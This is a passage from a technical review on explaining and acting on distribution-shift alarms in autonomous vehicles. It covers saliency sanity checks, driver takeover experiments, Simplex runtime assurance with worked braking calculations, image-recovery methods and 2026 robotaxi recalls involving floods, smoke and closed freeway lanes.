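When the memory monitor marks a cyclist in red, the picture doesn't establish that the cyclist set off the alarm or that the braking system can't handle cyclists, though a viewer will probably assume both. An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what raised the monitor's score, correct about the cause if it identifies the change that makes the learned component fail, and useful if people make better decisions with it than without it.

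An explanation can have one of these properties without the other. The red patch is largely faithful, because one image comparison produces both the patch and the score. But that comparison doesn't use the distance network, so the patch can't show why the network misjudges the gap. The table shows how this distinction applies to the other forms of explanation.

| Explanation | Connection to the alarm | Connection to the cause of a failure |
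|---|---|---|
| Closest stored image | Its distance from the frame is the score | None, because the comparison ignores the controller |
| Red pixels | They come from the same comparison as the score | None, for the same reason |
| Latent variable labelled "rain" | Its own divergence sets off the alarm | Names the shift, if the variable follows only rain |
| Sentence from a language model | Often none, because a separate model writes it | May name the cause, but may also be a plausible guess |
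| Attention map | Direct, if the monitor scores the map itself | Shows what influenced the output, if the method is reliable |
| Predicted distance to a wall | The margin is the score | None, because it uses only positions and past errors |

### Restoring the marked region

If the marked pixels caused an alarm, replacing them with ordinary ones should stop it. For the memory monitor, a designer can test this by copying the matching pixels from the closest memory into the frame and recomputing the distance.

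In an invented example, a frame is at a distance of 0.40 from its closest memory, and the alarm threshold is 0.30. The squared distance, 0.16, is the average squared difference over all pixels. A cyclist covers 5% of the image, and the squared difference there averages 0.8, so the cyclist contributes 0.04. Restoring those pixels lowers the squared distance to 0.12 and the distance to 0.35, which is still above the threshold. The cyclist is the most unusual part of the image, but the alarm would have sounded without it. If the original distance had been 0.32, the same restoration would have lowered it to 0.25, and the alarm would not have sounded.

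As a control, the designer can restore a random 5% of the pixels, which would lower the squared distance by only about 0.008. Restoring the pixels that the memory monitor marks will nearly always lower it more, because the program picks the pixels that differ most. Whether the flag clears is therefore more informative than whether the marks outperform the control.

Many removal tests cover the region with a plain patch, but the patch is unfamiliar too and can raise the score. It can also disrupt the controller, as the black rectangle did in the robot-arm experiment by Mahato and Ren. A simulator avoids these problems because it can render the same moment again without the cyclist.

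A simulator also lets the designer test the cause of an error by putting a car where the cyclist was, at the same distance, and running the distance network again. If the error disappears, the kind of obstacle was responsible. If it remains, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the lighting or the road, even though the red pixels were on the cyclist. Removing the reflections from the small racing car's laser scans tested a cause in this way, but it doesn't show whether any monitor's explanation would have pointed to the reflections.

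### Injecting a known shift

Researchers can also create a known shift and check whether the monitor identifies it. Ramakrishna and colleagues did this with rain and brightness. Their monitor did well on a familiar road but apparently much worse on a new one, where the correct answer was neither rain nor brightness. A test of explanations therefore needs some shifts that are not on the monitor's list, because otherwise a monitor that always selects the most likely item can score well.

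Yang and colleagues also injected known shifts, including 27 recordings with a bicycle, but they counted only the alarms. Their 2024 paper supports the heat maps with two highlighted frames, one with the cyclist and one with the painted lines. Like the 2022 version, it relies on examples and reports no accuracy rate for the highlighting and no user study.

The missing rate would be easy to measure in a simulator that records which pixels belong to the cyclist. Suppose the monitor marks 1,000 pixels red, and 600 of them fall on a cyclist who covers 800 pixels. Then 60% of the red pixels are on the cyclist, and 75% of the cyclist's pixels are red. The designer would need both figures, since marking the whole frame red would cover the cyclist completely.

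### Randomising the network

Attention maps need a different check, because they are supposed to show how a trained network uses its input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposes replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network has learned, and it is useless for finding the network's faults. The test can randomise all the weights at once, one layer after another, or only a single layer. A companion test trains the network on shuffled labels, so there is no real relationship between inputs and labels for a map to reveal.

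The paper's example is a function with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If x₁ is 0, the first entry is 0 whatever the weights are. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, where black pixels are 0, these methods mark nothing outside the digit, so the result looks like a sensible explanation even if the network's weights are random.

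*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found this effect. With a network trained on random labels, the gradient-times-input map still showed the shape of a handwritten 3. Another common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of an image classifier were randomized. The paper's modified versions removed much of this structure. In a driving system, the equivalent would be a map that traces lane markings and the edges of vehicles regardless of what the network had learned. An engineer would expect a steering network to use those features, so the map would seem right.

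Later work suggests that the problem depends on the method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified during back-propagation responded to random weights, provided the maps were not multiplied by the input. Infidelity, which is higher when a map poorly predicts the effect of changes to the input, increased significantly once two or three layers were random. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, hardly moved, so a map can be very stable and still be uninformative about the network.

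Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. A program that used the weights as a seed for drawing random dots would pass, since new weights would give new dots. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed full randomisation, so the test couldn't rank them. The paper also measured how a network's output changed as parts of the image were removed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) concludes that the model uses the regions marked in its maps, because the maps had low similarity to the originals after randomisation. This result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but showing that the model uses those regions also requires a removal test.

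*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to object detectors, a task closer to driving. Randomising the distance network would not change the memory monitor's red pixels, because the monitor does not use that network. This is not a defect in a monitor of unfamiliar images, but an engineer would be wrong to read the marks as an explanation of the network's reasoning. The suitable check for this monitor is to replace its memories with unrelated images and confirm that the marks change.

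### Telling drivers why they must take over

An accurate explanation has little value if it doesn't help anyone act better. Yang and colleagues suggest that their highlighted pixels could help drivers decide whether to stay in autonomous mode. No experiment has tested this, but several have tested explanations in simulated cars.

*An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people in a driving simulator. The car had Level 3 automation, which drives by itself but requires the driver to take over on request. It could not handle curves with a radius below 230 m or fog that cut visibility below 40 m, and it issued a takeover request ten seconds before reaching either limit. All participants had read about these limits in a manual.

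One group of 15 heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the trigger, as in "Thick fog, take over!" The third group heard the trigger too, and after they switched the automation back on, they heard a ten-second explanation of why the car couldn't handle the situation, including the 40 m or 230 m threshold. Over 13 drives with eight takeover requests, fog and curves often appeared together, so the drivers had to work out which one mattered. On the fourteenth drive, the car approached a sharp curve and the request failed. The automation then switched off, and the car hit the guardrail unless the driver took over within about 1.5 seconds.

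| Spoken message | Median score on the car's limits, out of 13 | Took over before the automation switched off | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over" only | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| With the trigger | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| With the trigger, and the reason afterwards | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The extra information didn't increase the drivers' reported workload. The number of collisions differed significantly across the three groups taken together, but the groups were small. If explaining the reason had no effect beyond naming the trigger, a gap at least as large as six collisions against one would still occur about 8% of the time. The participants were aged 22 to 28. The final drive took place in the same session as the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

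A bigger obstacle to applying this result to distribution shift is that the drivers learned two rules with clear thresholds, and the experimenters made sure that every explanation was true. A car with an operational design domain can have rules like these, but a monitor that compares images has no such rule for drivers to learn, since they can't learn to recognise a structural distance of 0.30 through the windscreen. The monitor could show drivers which scenes tend to trigger it, but nobody has tested whether they learn a monitor's limits from such examples.

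The final drive had no alert, so it doesn't measure whether naming the trigger helps at the moment of a takeover. Matsuo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a light bar that indicated roadblocks led to faster reactions and more time before a collision. In another experiment, the words "crosswalk ahead" helped drivers avoid crashes more than a general order to take over did, and worked better than the longer "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians".

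In a newer experiment with 64 participants, drivers with an explanatory display controlled the car more smoothly, with 58% less deviation in steering angle and 46% less in sideways speed, according to *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a description published with the experiment's dataset. The display did not significantly shorten takeover times in planned or unplanned takeovers, so measuring only reaction times would have missed this benefit. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reviews earlier research that similarly found that takeover time alone does not show how safe a takeover is, and that the driver's mental load and grasp of the situation also matter.

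The display also raised trust considerably. The description suggests that it may have calibrated trust appropriately, but higher trust alone doesn't establish that. To test calibration, the experimenters would have to use a display that is sometimes wrong and check whether trust falls when it is.

### Wrong explanations and too much trust

Faulty explanations can damage trust in a car that drives well. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed simulated drives to 232 people and varied the errors in the car's explanations while keeping the driving identical. Errors lowered participants' comfort, willingness to rely on the car, satisfaction with the explanations, and even their ratings of the car's driving ability. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports the same pattern in more detail, with ratings highest for accurate explanations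 and lowest for the most serious errors. Even with accurate explanations, comfort was only middling to low.

If a monitor's heat map marks a harmless billboard, it could lead a passenger to distrust a car that is driving correctly. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that more specific explanations increased both passengers' perceived safety and their desire to take control. The passengers couldn't take control, so it's unclear whether they would have intervened at the right moments. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites search-and-rescue trials with expert operators in which human intervention helped in some situations but was unneeded or harmful in others.

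The opposite danger is that people accept wrong advice because it comes with an explanation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students managed uninhabited vehicles. In each of 200 missions, a program recommended one of two vehicles, and the participant had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject the advice. The program was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the program had calculated its scores and which conditions, such as rain, the calculation included.

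With the extra detail, participants accepted correct advice more often, decided faster, and reported a lower workload and more trust. They did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the detailed display faithfully showed the evidence they needed. If the program had overlooked the rain, for instance, the rain symbol was missing from its chart.

In this experiment, agreeing every time would have been right in three missions out of four. Alarms from a monitor can be much less reliable. In the collision tests by Marques and colleagues, only about a quarter of the alarms were for real dangers, so an operator would have to reject most of them, and the explanations in the experiment didn't improve that skill. However, the experiment's participants were novices with a single task. Studies with experts in more realistic settings have generally found that transparency improves performance,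 according to the paper on the experiment.

The same experiment tested whether showing the program's confidence helps, which is relevant to whether a monitor should show its score to an operator. Half of the participants could see whether the program was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. They rejected more advice, including correct advice, when confidence was lower, and overall accuracy did not improve. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which confidence information did reduce acceptance of wrong advice. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually the best choice. A confidence display may therefore help most when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong.

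Explanations can also weaken the skills an operator needs when the system fails. The master's thesis *Explainable Alerts for Drone Swarm-based Search and Rescue* (Andersen and Michaelsen, 2023) discusses how hard it is to keep users from losing expertise when they trust the AI too much. It also found that people under a high mental load responded to alerts significantly faster but did not necessarily make more mistakes.

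None of these experiments compares a memory monitor's stored image with its heat map. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested feature-based, example-based and combined explanations with 274 participants, and they describe the earlier evidence on how such styles affect reliance as mixed. Yang and colleagues offer both styles, but designers don't yet have good evidence for preferring one.

### Alarm fatigue

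People who hear many false alarms tend to stop responding to them, which is the alarm fatigue that Lin and Lee warn about.

The problem is worse when real hazards are rare. The earlier estimate for a 1% false-alarm rate was up to 120 false alarms an hour. If a real hazard appears once every ten hours, an operator could face 1,200 false alarms for each real one. An operator who ignored every alarm would then be right more than 99.9% of the time, which would reinforce the habit.

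A clear explanation can help the operator dismiss a false alarm faster. But at three seconds each, 120 explanations an hour still take the operator's eyes off the road for six minutes. And if most red patches turn out to be billboards and shadows, the operator may dismiss the one that marks a cyclist just as quickly.

Explanations can do more to reduce false alarms when engineers review them after the drive. Suppose 80 of the 120 alarms mark billboards. An engineer can add billboard scenes to the memories and the calibration set, which should remove most of those alarms. The engineer would then have to check that the monitor still detects a cyclist in front of a billboard.

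### Seconds for a driver, days for an engineer

Matsuo and colleagues put the usual response to a takeover request at about 10 seconds, with another 25 to 30 seconds before the driver has stable control. On the road with painted lines, the memory monitor warned an average of 60 frames before the crashes, which is only a few seconds. A driver who had been reading would probably hit the fence before responding, and studying a heat map would use up part of that time. An attentive driver could react sooner, but two words would help more than a picture. Explaining an alarm in real time therefore makes the most sense with short spoken cues, and in vehicles that can slow down or stop while a person decides.

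An explanation after the event avoids the time limit, and the low collision count in the experiment by Matsuo and colleagues suggests that it can prepare drivers for the next event. But *Explaining autonomous drones*, a paper on the COGLE project, describes a user study in which explanations after each decision had only a small effect on people's ability to work out which of two drones was better for a mission. The results probably differ because the drivers had to learn two thresholds, while the drone users had to predict how a complex planner would perform on new missions. Learning where a neural network fails is probably closer to the drone task.

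Unlike a driver, an engineer with several days can compare hundreds of alarms, restore the marked pixels, rerun the scene in a simulator and discard an explanation that fails these tests. Yang and colleagues expect their feedback to be especially useful to the system designer. Helping engineers is the most plausible use of heat maps and stored images, but it also lacks a controlled test. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same recordings from a car with a planted fault, show the explanations to only one group, and measure how many engineers in each group find the fault and how long they take.

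## Acting on an explained alarm

In an emergency, a program has to choose how the vehicle responds to an alarm. An explanation is useful at that moment only if it leads the program to choose a better response than it would with the alarm alone.

### The Simplex architecture

A common design for automatic responses is *Simplex*, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. It is a form of *runtime assurance*, which keeps a system safe in operation by monitoring an untrusted component and switching to a trusted response when necessary. The learned controller operates the system in ordinary conditions. If a monitor detects that the system is about to become unsafe, a switch hands control to a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical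 Systems* (2021), the fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from crashing into the ground, is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The learned controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

To keep the system safe, the fallback must take over while the state is still *recoverable*. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, keeps the system within its safety limits from then on. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 10 m behind a stopped car, is still within its limits because it hasn't hit anything. But at a deceleration of 8 m/s² it needs v²/(2a), or 14.1 m, to stop. A fallback that only brakes will hit the stopped car, so the state is not recoverable with that fallback.

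When recovery depends on several quantities at once, the recoverable states can form an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x lists the deviations from the desired state and the matrix P depends on the fallback controller. Suppose the condition for keeping a car in its lane is (e/2)² + s² < 1, where the car is e metres from the centre of the lane and moving sideways at s metres per second. The fallback can recover from an offset of 1.5 m if the car isn't drifting, or from a drift of 0.8 m/s if the car is at the centre. If the car has both that offset and that drift, the left side is 1.20, so the fallback can't guarantee to keep the car in its lane.

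A monitor that waits until the state reaches the edge of this set will switch too late, because the state keeps changing until the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, shrinking the set by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. In the braking example, a step lasts 50 ms. If the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car may be 0.75 m closer after one step and need 14.3 m to stop, so the monitor has to switch at a gap of 15.1 m.

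Some fallback controllers are too complex to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks during operation instead. Before the vehicle carries out a command from the learned controller, a program checks whether the fallback would still have a safe path afterwards. If so, the program stores that path and allows the command. Otherwise, the vehicle follows the last stored path. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

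### How late the switch can come

The margin for one time step is too small if the switch has to wait for a shift monitor that judges a window of frames. A six-frame window at 20 frames a second lasts 0.3 seconds. If the alarm sounds only when all six frames come from the new conditions, a car at 15 m/s covers 4.5 m before braking starts. The table adds this distance to the 14.1 m the car needs to stop. The longer delays are measured averages for the monitors that Cai and Koutsoukos tested on the braking car and for AESOP's queries to GPT-3.5.

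| Source of the delay | Delay | Distance covered before braking | Gap needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 0.05 s | 0.75 m | 14.8 m |
| Six-frame window | 0.3 s | 4.5 m | 18.6 m |
| Cumulative-sum monitor, fastest setting | 0.6 s | 9 m | 23.1 m |
| Cumulative-sum monitor, slowest setting | 1.2 s | 18 m | 32.1 m |
| Query to a language model | 3.1 s | 46.5 m | 60.6 m |

These gaps hold only if the speed is constant and the brakes respond at once. If the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the six-frame window, the gap rises from 18.6 to 20.4 m. A designer also has to plan for the longest delay, which an average does not limit.

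The last row suggests that the car should first start a response that leaves other responses possible, such as moderate braking, while a slower program works out the cause. AESOP's planner similarly keeps several safe trajectories available while the language model runs. If the explanation then shows that the alarm was harmless, the car has lost only a few seconds.

### When the monitor and the fallback use the same camera

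The safety condition assumes that the monitor's estimate of the state is correct. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* states that the guarantee holds only if the monitor's decision logic and the fallback both work correctly, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. But even if the switching logic works as designed, a monitor in the braking car that takes the gap from the distance network will switch too late if heavy rain makes the network overestimate the gap. With an error of 11 m, the monitor switches at a true gap of 4.1 m instead of 15.1 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h even with full braking.

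An alarm about distribution shift is useful here because it casts doubt on the network's estimate of the gap, so the program can switch to another source, such as radar. Any fallback controller must also avoid relying on that estimate. A verified braking controller is no safer than the learned one if it gets its distance from a network impaired by rain. A fallback that brakes to a halt without measuring the gap avoids this problem.

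*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* organises such dependencies by deriving each component's switching rule from the assumptions the component makes about its environment. A braking controller might assume that the distance error stays below 2 m. An alarm from the distance network's monitor would mean that the controller can no longer rely on this assumption, and the controller's switching rule would determine the response.

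### Choosing the response from the explanation

With a yes-or-no alarm, the program has to respond to every shift in the same way, and that response has to suit the worst of them. If the alarm also explains the shift, the program can choose a response that fits it. The table gives plausible responses for a car with several sensors.

| Explanation | Response | Reason | Danger if the explanation is wrong |
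|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Rely on the laser scanner or radar | They don't need daylight | The other sensor may have the same problem, as in fog |
| Fog | Drive more slowly | The car must be able to stop within the distance it can see | The car reaches an unknown object at reduced speed |
| Unknown object in the lane | Stop | The network may misjudge the distance | A needless stop can cause a collision from behind |
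| Faulty camera | Ignore that camera | The other sensors still work | The car discards a correct warning |

In fog, the program can calculate the highest speed at which the car can stop within the distance it can see. Suppose the car can see 40 m, reacts after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road. At v m/s, it needs 0.3v + v²/8 metres to stop, which reaches 40 m at about 60 km/h. If visibility falls to 20 m, the limit is about 41 km/h. The program can't do this calculation if the monitor reports only "fog", because it needs to know how thick the fog is. The ordered weather variable that Das and colleagues train would be more useful than a category, although it would have to give sensible values for fog thicker than any in the training data.

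Even a monitor that explains its scores well has to compare sensors to tell a faulty camera from fog. If one camera's images blur while its neighbours' stay sharp, the lens is the likely cause. If they all blur at once, the cause is probably outside the car.

Existing experiments cover parts of this idea. The simulated drone flights with AESOP tested the planner, and the written descriptions of air-taxi flights tested the language model's choice of response. A complete test would have to score both together, from the image to the landing.

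In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several fallback controllers and construct the set of recoverable states during operation, according to the context. Their Simplex system kept the robot safe while they injected faults. It also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating recorded behaviour.

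The braking car shows the benefit of a context-dependent recoverable set. On a wet road with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car needs 28.1 m to stop from 15 m/s, twice as much as on a dry one. A designer with a single recoverable set always has to assume a wet road, so the fallback would take over in many situations that the learned controller could handle. If the system correctly identifies a dry road, it can wait until the gap is about 15 m. But if it reports "dry" on a wet road and switches at 15.1 m, the car hits the obstacle at roughly 37 km/h. An explanation that lets the system delay the fallback therefore has to meet a much higher standard than one that only makes it switch earlier.

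### Wrong explanations and the default response

A wrong explanation can be worse than none. Suppose a cyclist triggers an alarm. A car that stops at every unexplained alarm will stop, but if its monitor wrongly attributes the alarm to fog, the car will only slow down and may hit the cyclist. The monitor by Ramakrishna and colleagues apparently did badly on an unfamiliar road, where the real change was new buildings. A program that relied on its explanations there could have prepared for rain or a change in brightness instead.

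How sure must the program be? Let q be the probability that the cause is an object in the lane, and suppose that hitting it costs C times as much as a needless stop. Slowing down has an expected cost of qC, and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − q. Slowing down is the better choice only if:

q < 1/(C + 1)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the program should slow down instead of stopping only when the probability of an object is below about 0.1%. A conformal p-value doesn't give this probability, because it measures how rare a score is in ordinary driving. To estimate the probability, a designer would need many recordings with and without an object, including some from roads that the monitor has never seen.

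Few monitors could justify such confidence today, so the program needs a conservative default for unclear cases. One rule is to choose the response that is safe under every cause that is still plausible. If the evidence fits both fog and an object, the car stops. A single explanation may make the response stricter, but the program relaxes it only when a second, independent source supports the explanation, such as a radar that detects nothing in the lane when the explanation is "fog". This rule gives up some of the benefit of explanations, and the program must use the default for every shift that isn't on the monitor's list.

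Stopping is not always the safest response. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that a 2025 power outage in San Francisco caused Waymo robotaxis to stop in the middle of city streets. In April 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic. A car that stops in its lane is a nuisance on a quiet street but a serious hazard on a freeway. When a shift affects a whole fleet, all of its cars may default to stopping at once and block roads that emergency vehicles need. The default therefore has to depend on the location, and designers have to check that it is recoverable there.

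### Returning control to the learned controller

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. That is hard to combine with a statistical monitor, which will raise some false alarms. By the earlier estimate, a 1% false-alarm rate allows up to one false alarm every 30 seconds. At that rate, a car that never switched back would use its learned controller for about half a minute per trip. If the fallback instead drove for ten seconds after each alarm, it would still be in control a third of the time.

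Phan and colleagues add a *reverse switch*, which returns control to the neural controller, and they retrain that controller after it produces a potentially unsafe command. They applied the design to a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas. Returning control too early can make the system alternate rapidly between the two controllers. A designer can prevent this by setting stricter conditions for the return than for the switch, such as twice the necessary gap and ten seconds without an alarm.

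An explanation can improve this rule because different causes end in different ways. Rain may ease after a few minutes, while a faulty camera stays faulty until someone repairs it. An object in the lane remains dangerous until the car has passed it or the object has moved away. The camera may lose sight of the object before then, so the alarm stopping is weak evidence that the danger is over.

Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 over an error of this kind. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in May a car recognised the signal of a police officer directing traffic at a junction and correctly stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the road ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, The Straits Times reported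 in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Correcting the image instead of abstaining

Lin and Lee call abstaining on unfamiliar inputs "detect and abstain". Besides objecting to needless alarms and inaction, they argue that training can't remove the problem, because a vehicle may always meet conditions that nobody included, even if engineers add more varied images or adapt the network to a new domain. They instead propose "monitor and recover", which combines the safety monitoring described earlier with a program that modifies shifted data so that the network can keep making decisions.

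Their objection to inaction is weaker against Simplex, where a fallback controller takes over when the learned one has to stop. It applies fully when there is no good fallback. For example, a car with only a camera has no other way to find its lane at night, so repairing the image may be its best option. Frequent needless switching is still a problem in both designs.

The recovery method, SuperStAR, alters new images to bring them back towards the training distribution. It uses a list of *transforms*, operations that change how an image looks and are meant to preserve its content. They include removing noise and *histogram equalisation*, which spreads the brightness values over the available range. An agent trained by reinforcement learning selects a transform based on a summary of the current images. The program applies it, and the agent selects the next one based on the result. During training,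 the agent's reward depends on how close the images are to a validation set of normal ones. The classifier receives the final images and needs no retraining.

The measure of closeness is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average amount by which the values in one collection have to move to match another. If three normal images have brightness values of 60, 70 and 80, and three evening images have values of 20, 30 and 40, the distance is 40. Brightening the evening images by 40 reduces the distance to 0, while brightening them by 60 leaves a distance of 20. Real images differ in more than brightness. Multiplying the pixel values of a dark image also multiplies its noise, so the agent may need to follow one transform with another.

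Lin and Lee tested the method on image classifiers under weather changes and image corruptions, and report that it partially recovers the classifiers' performance. The task would be harder in driving. Even an ordinary trip differs from a validation set that mixes many trips, so the agent might "correct" images that need no correction. Tests on classifiers also leave out the control loop, in which one wrong distance estimate affects later images.

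No transform can restore what the camera failed to record, so if fog hides the car ahead, increasing the contrast won't reveal it. Other shifts should not be removed. For example, erasing a cyclist would bring an image closer to the braking system's training data. The transforms are supposed to preserve content, but a noise filter could well smooth away a distant bicycle that covers a few dozen pixels. The image of the double-size car is already close to the training data, but the estimated distance is still wrong.

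The correction can also silence the alarm. The agent doesn't consult the classifier and tries only to reduce the distance to normal data. A monitor examining the corrected image would therefore tend to report a normal scene, whether or not the network had become more accurate. A designer would have to keep monitoring the original image, or check the result against a safety rule with an independent sensor, which is the "monitor" half of the proposal. Lin and Lee write that their own safety monitor must become more computationally efficient before it can run in real time. Until then, it is sensible to use recovered images only inside a Simplex design, where the learned controller may use them only as long as the fallback could still stop the car.

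An explanation could make the recovery safer by limiting the choice of transforms. If the monitor identifies darkness as the cause, the program can allow only brightening. If the monitor marks a compact region of the image, which suggests a new object, the program should leave the image unchanged and slow down.

### Flooded roads

Robotaxi recalls in 2026 provide real cases in which a vehicle met unusual conditions and responded badly. The reports that companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe how the vehicles behaved but not which monitors they ran, so they are evidence about responses, not about any detection method.

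On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. The explanation for the alarm was correct, but slowing down was the wrong response. Slowing down suits a hazard that limits visibility, but it doesn't stop a car from driving into an obstacle such as deep water.

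Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the conditions in which its cars may drive. It added weather-related controls and changed the maps to keep the cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and required an amended report describing it.

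A weather-based restriction depends on knowing about the flood before the car reaches it. On 20 May, a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car became stuck. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports Waymo's account that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before any of Waymo's own triggers could take effect. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) adds that Waymo did not answer a question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main. Weather-based restrictions don't help with those floods, so the car has to recognise the water and stop in time.

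AJC also reports on a passenger whose car got stuck three times in the same storm. The first time, the car was trying to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. Pulling over is a reasonable default, but the flood that prompted it also made the car park unsafe. A fallback that engineers verified for dry ground is not guaranteed to be safe in a flood. Later the car entered a flooded road at normal speed, and under a bridge it took the lane with more water while other cars were getting through in the next one. Twice, an agent had to reverse it out remotely.

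Waymo suspended service in six cities that month, Semafor reported. The problem returned with the autumn storms. On 18 November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Suspending a whole fleet is the most conservative response available, and in these storms Waymo did so only after cars had already driven into floodwater.

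### Heavy smoke

The Zoox recall followed an incident on 20 June 2026, when an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Emergency crews had not yet put out traffic cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote operator guided it out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. No one was hurt, and Zoox found no other event of this kind.

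Zoox first strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires, and on 15 July it released a software update to all 105 affected vehicles. The update improves how they detect and respond to smoke. Both matter, because hard braking after entry suggests that the car reacted with little room left. To stay in the recoverable set, a car approaching opaque smoke must be able to stop before the smoke begins, because it has no information about what is inside.

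Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* quotes a letter that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, sent to the industry that July. He wrote that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to detect them and respond properly a "functional insufficiency". By that standard, a company can't leave fire scenes to a general alarm for unfamiliar images. It has to design its cars to handle them, with a specific response.

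### Construction zones and closed lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

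When a system attaches a response to each explanation, two explanations can be correct at once but call for incompatible actions. For example, a slow vehicle ahead may call for changing lanes, while a closure in the next lane calls for staying. The designer also has to rank the responses or find an action that satisfies both explanations, such as braking behind the slow vehicle.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 systems. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, without requiring a certain diagnosis. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June, and by 29 June all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the update.

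Even so, Waymo cars were involved in eight further incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo narrowed its operating limits on 6 November, that three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, and that the company added further limits over the next two days. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo halted freeway trips in the rest of the country. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that the incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and that Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy.

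## Using monitors as evidence in a safety case

Waymo narrowed its operating limits only after its cars had driven into floodwater and closed lanes. A safety case should set out such limits before deployment, with evidence that the system is safe within them. According to Hodge and colleagues, engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle, work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard, and use this analysis to derive requirements for the component. The company must get the case approved before deployment and maintain it as long as the vehicle is in use.

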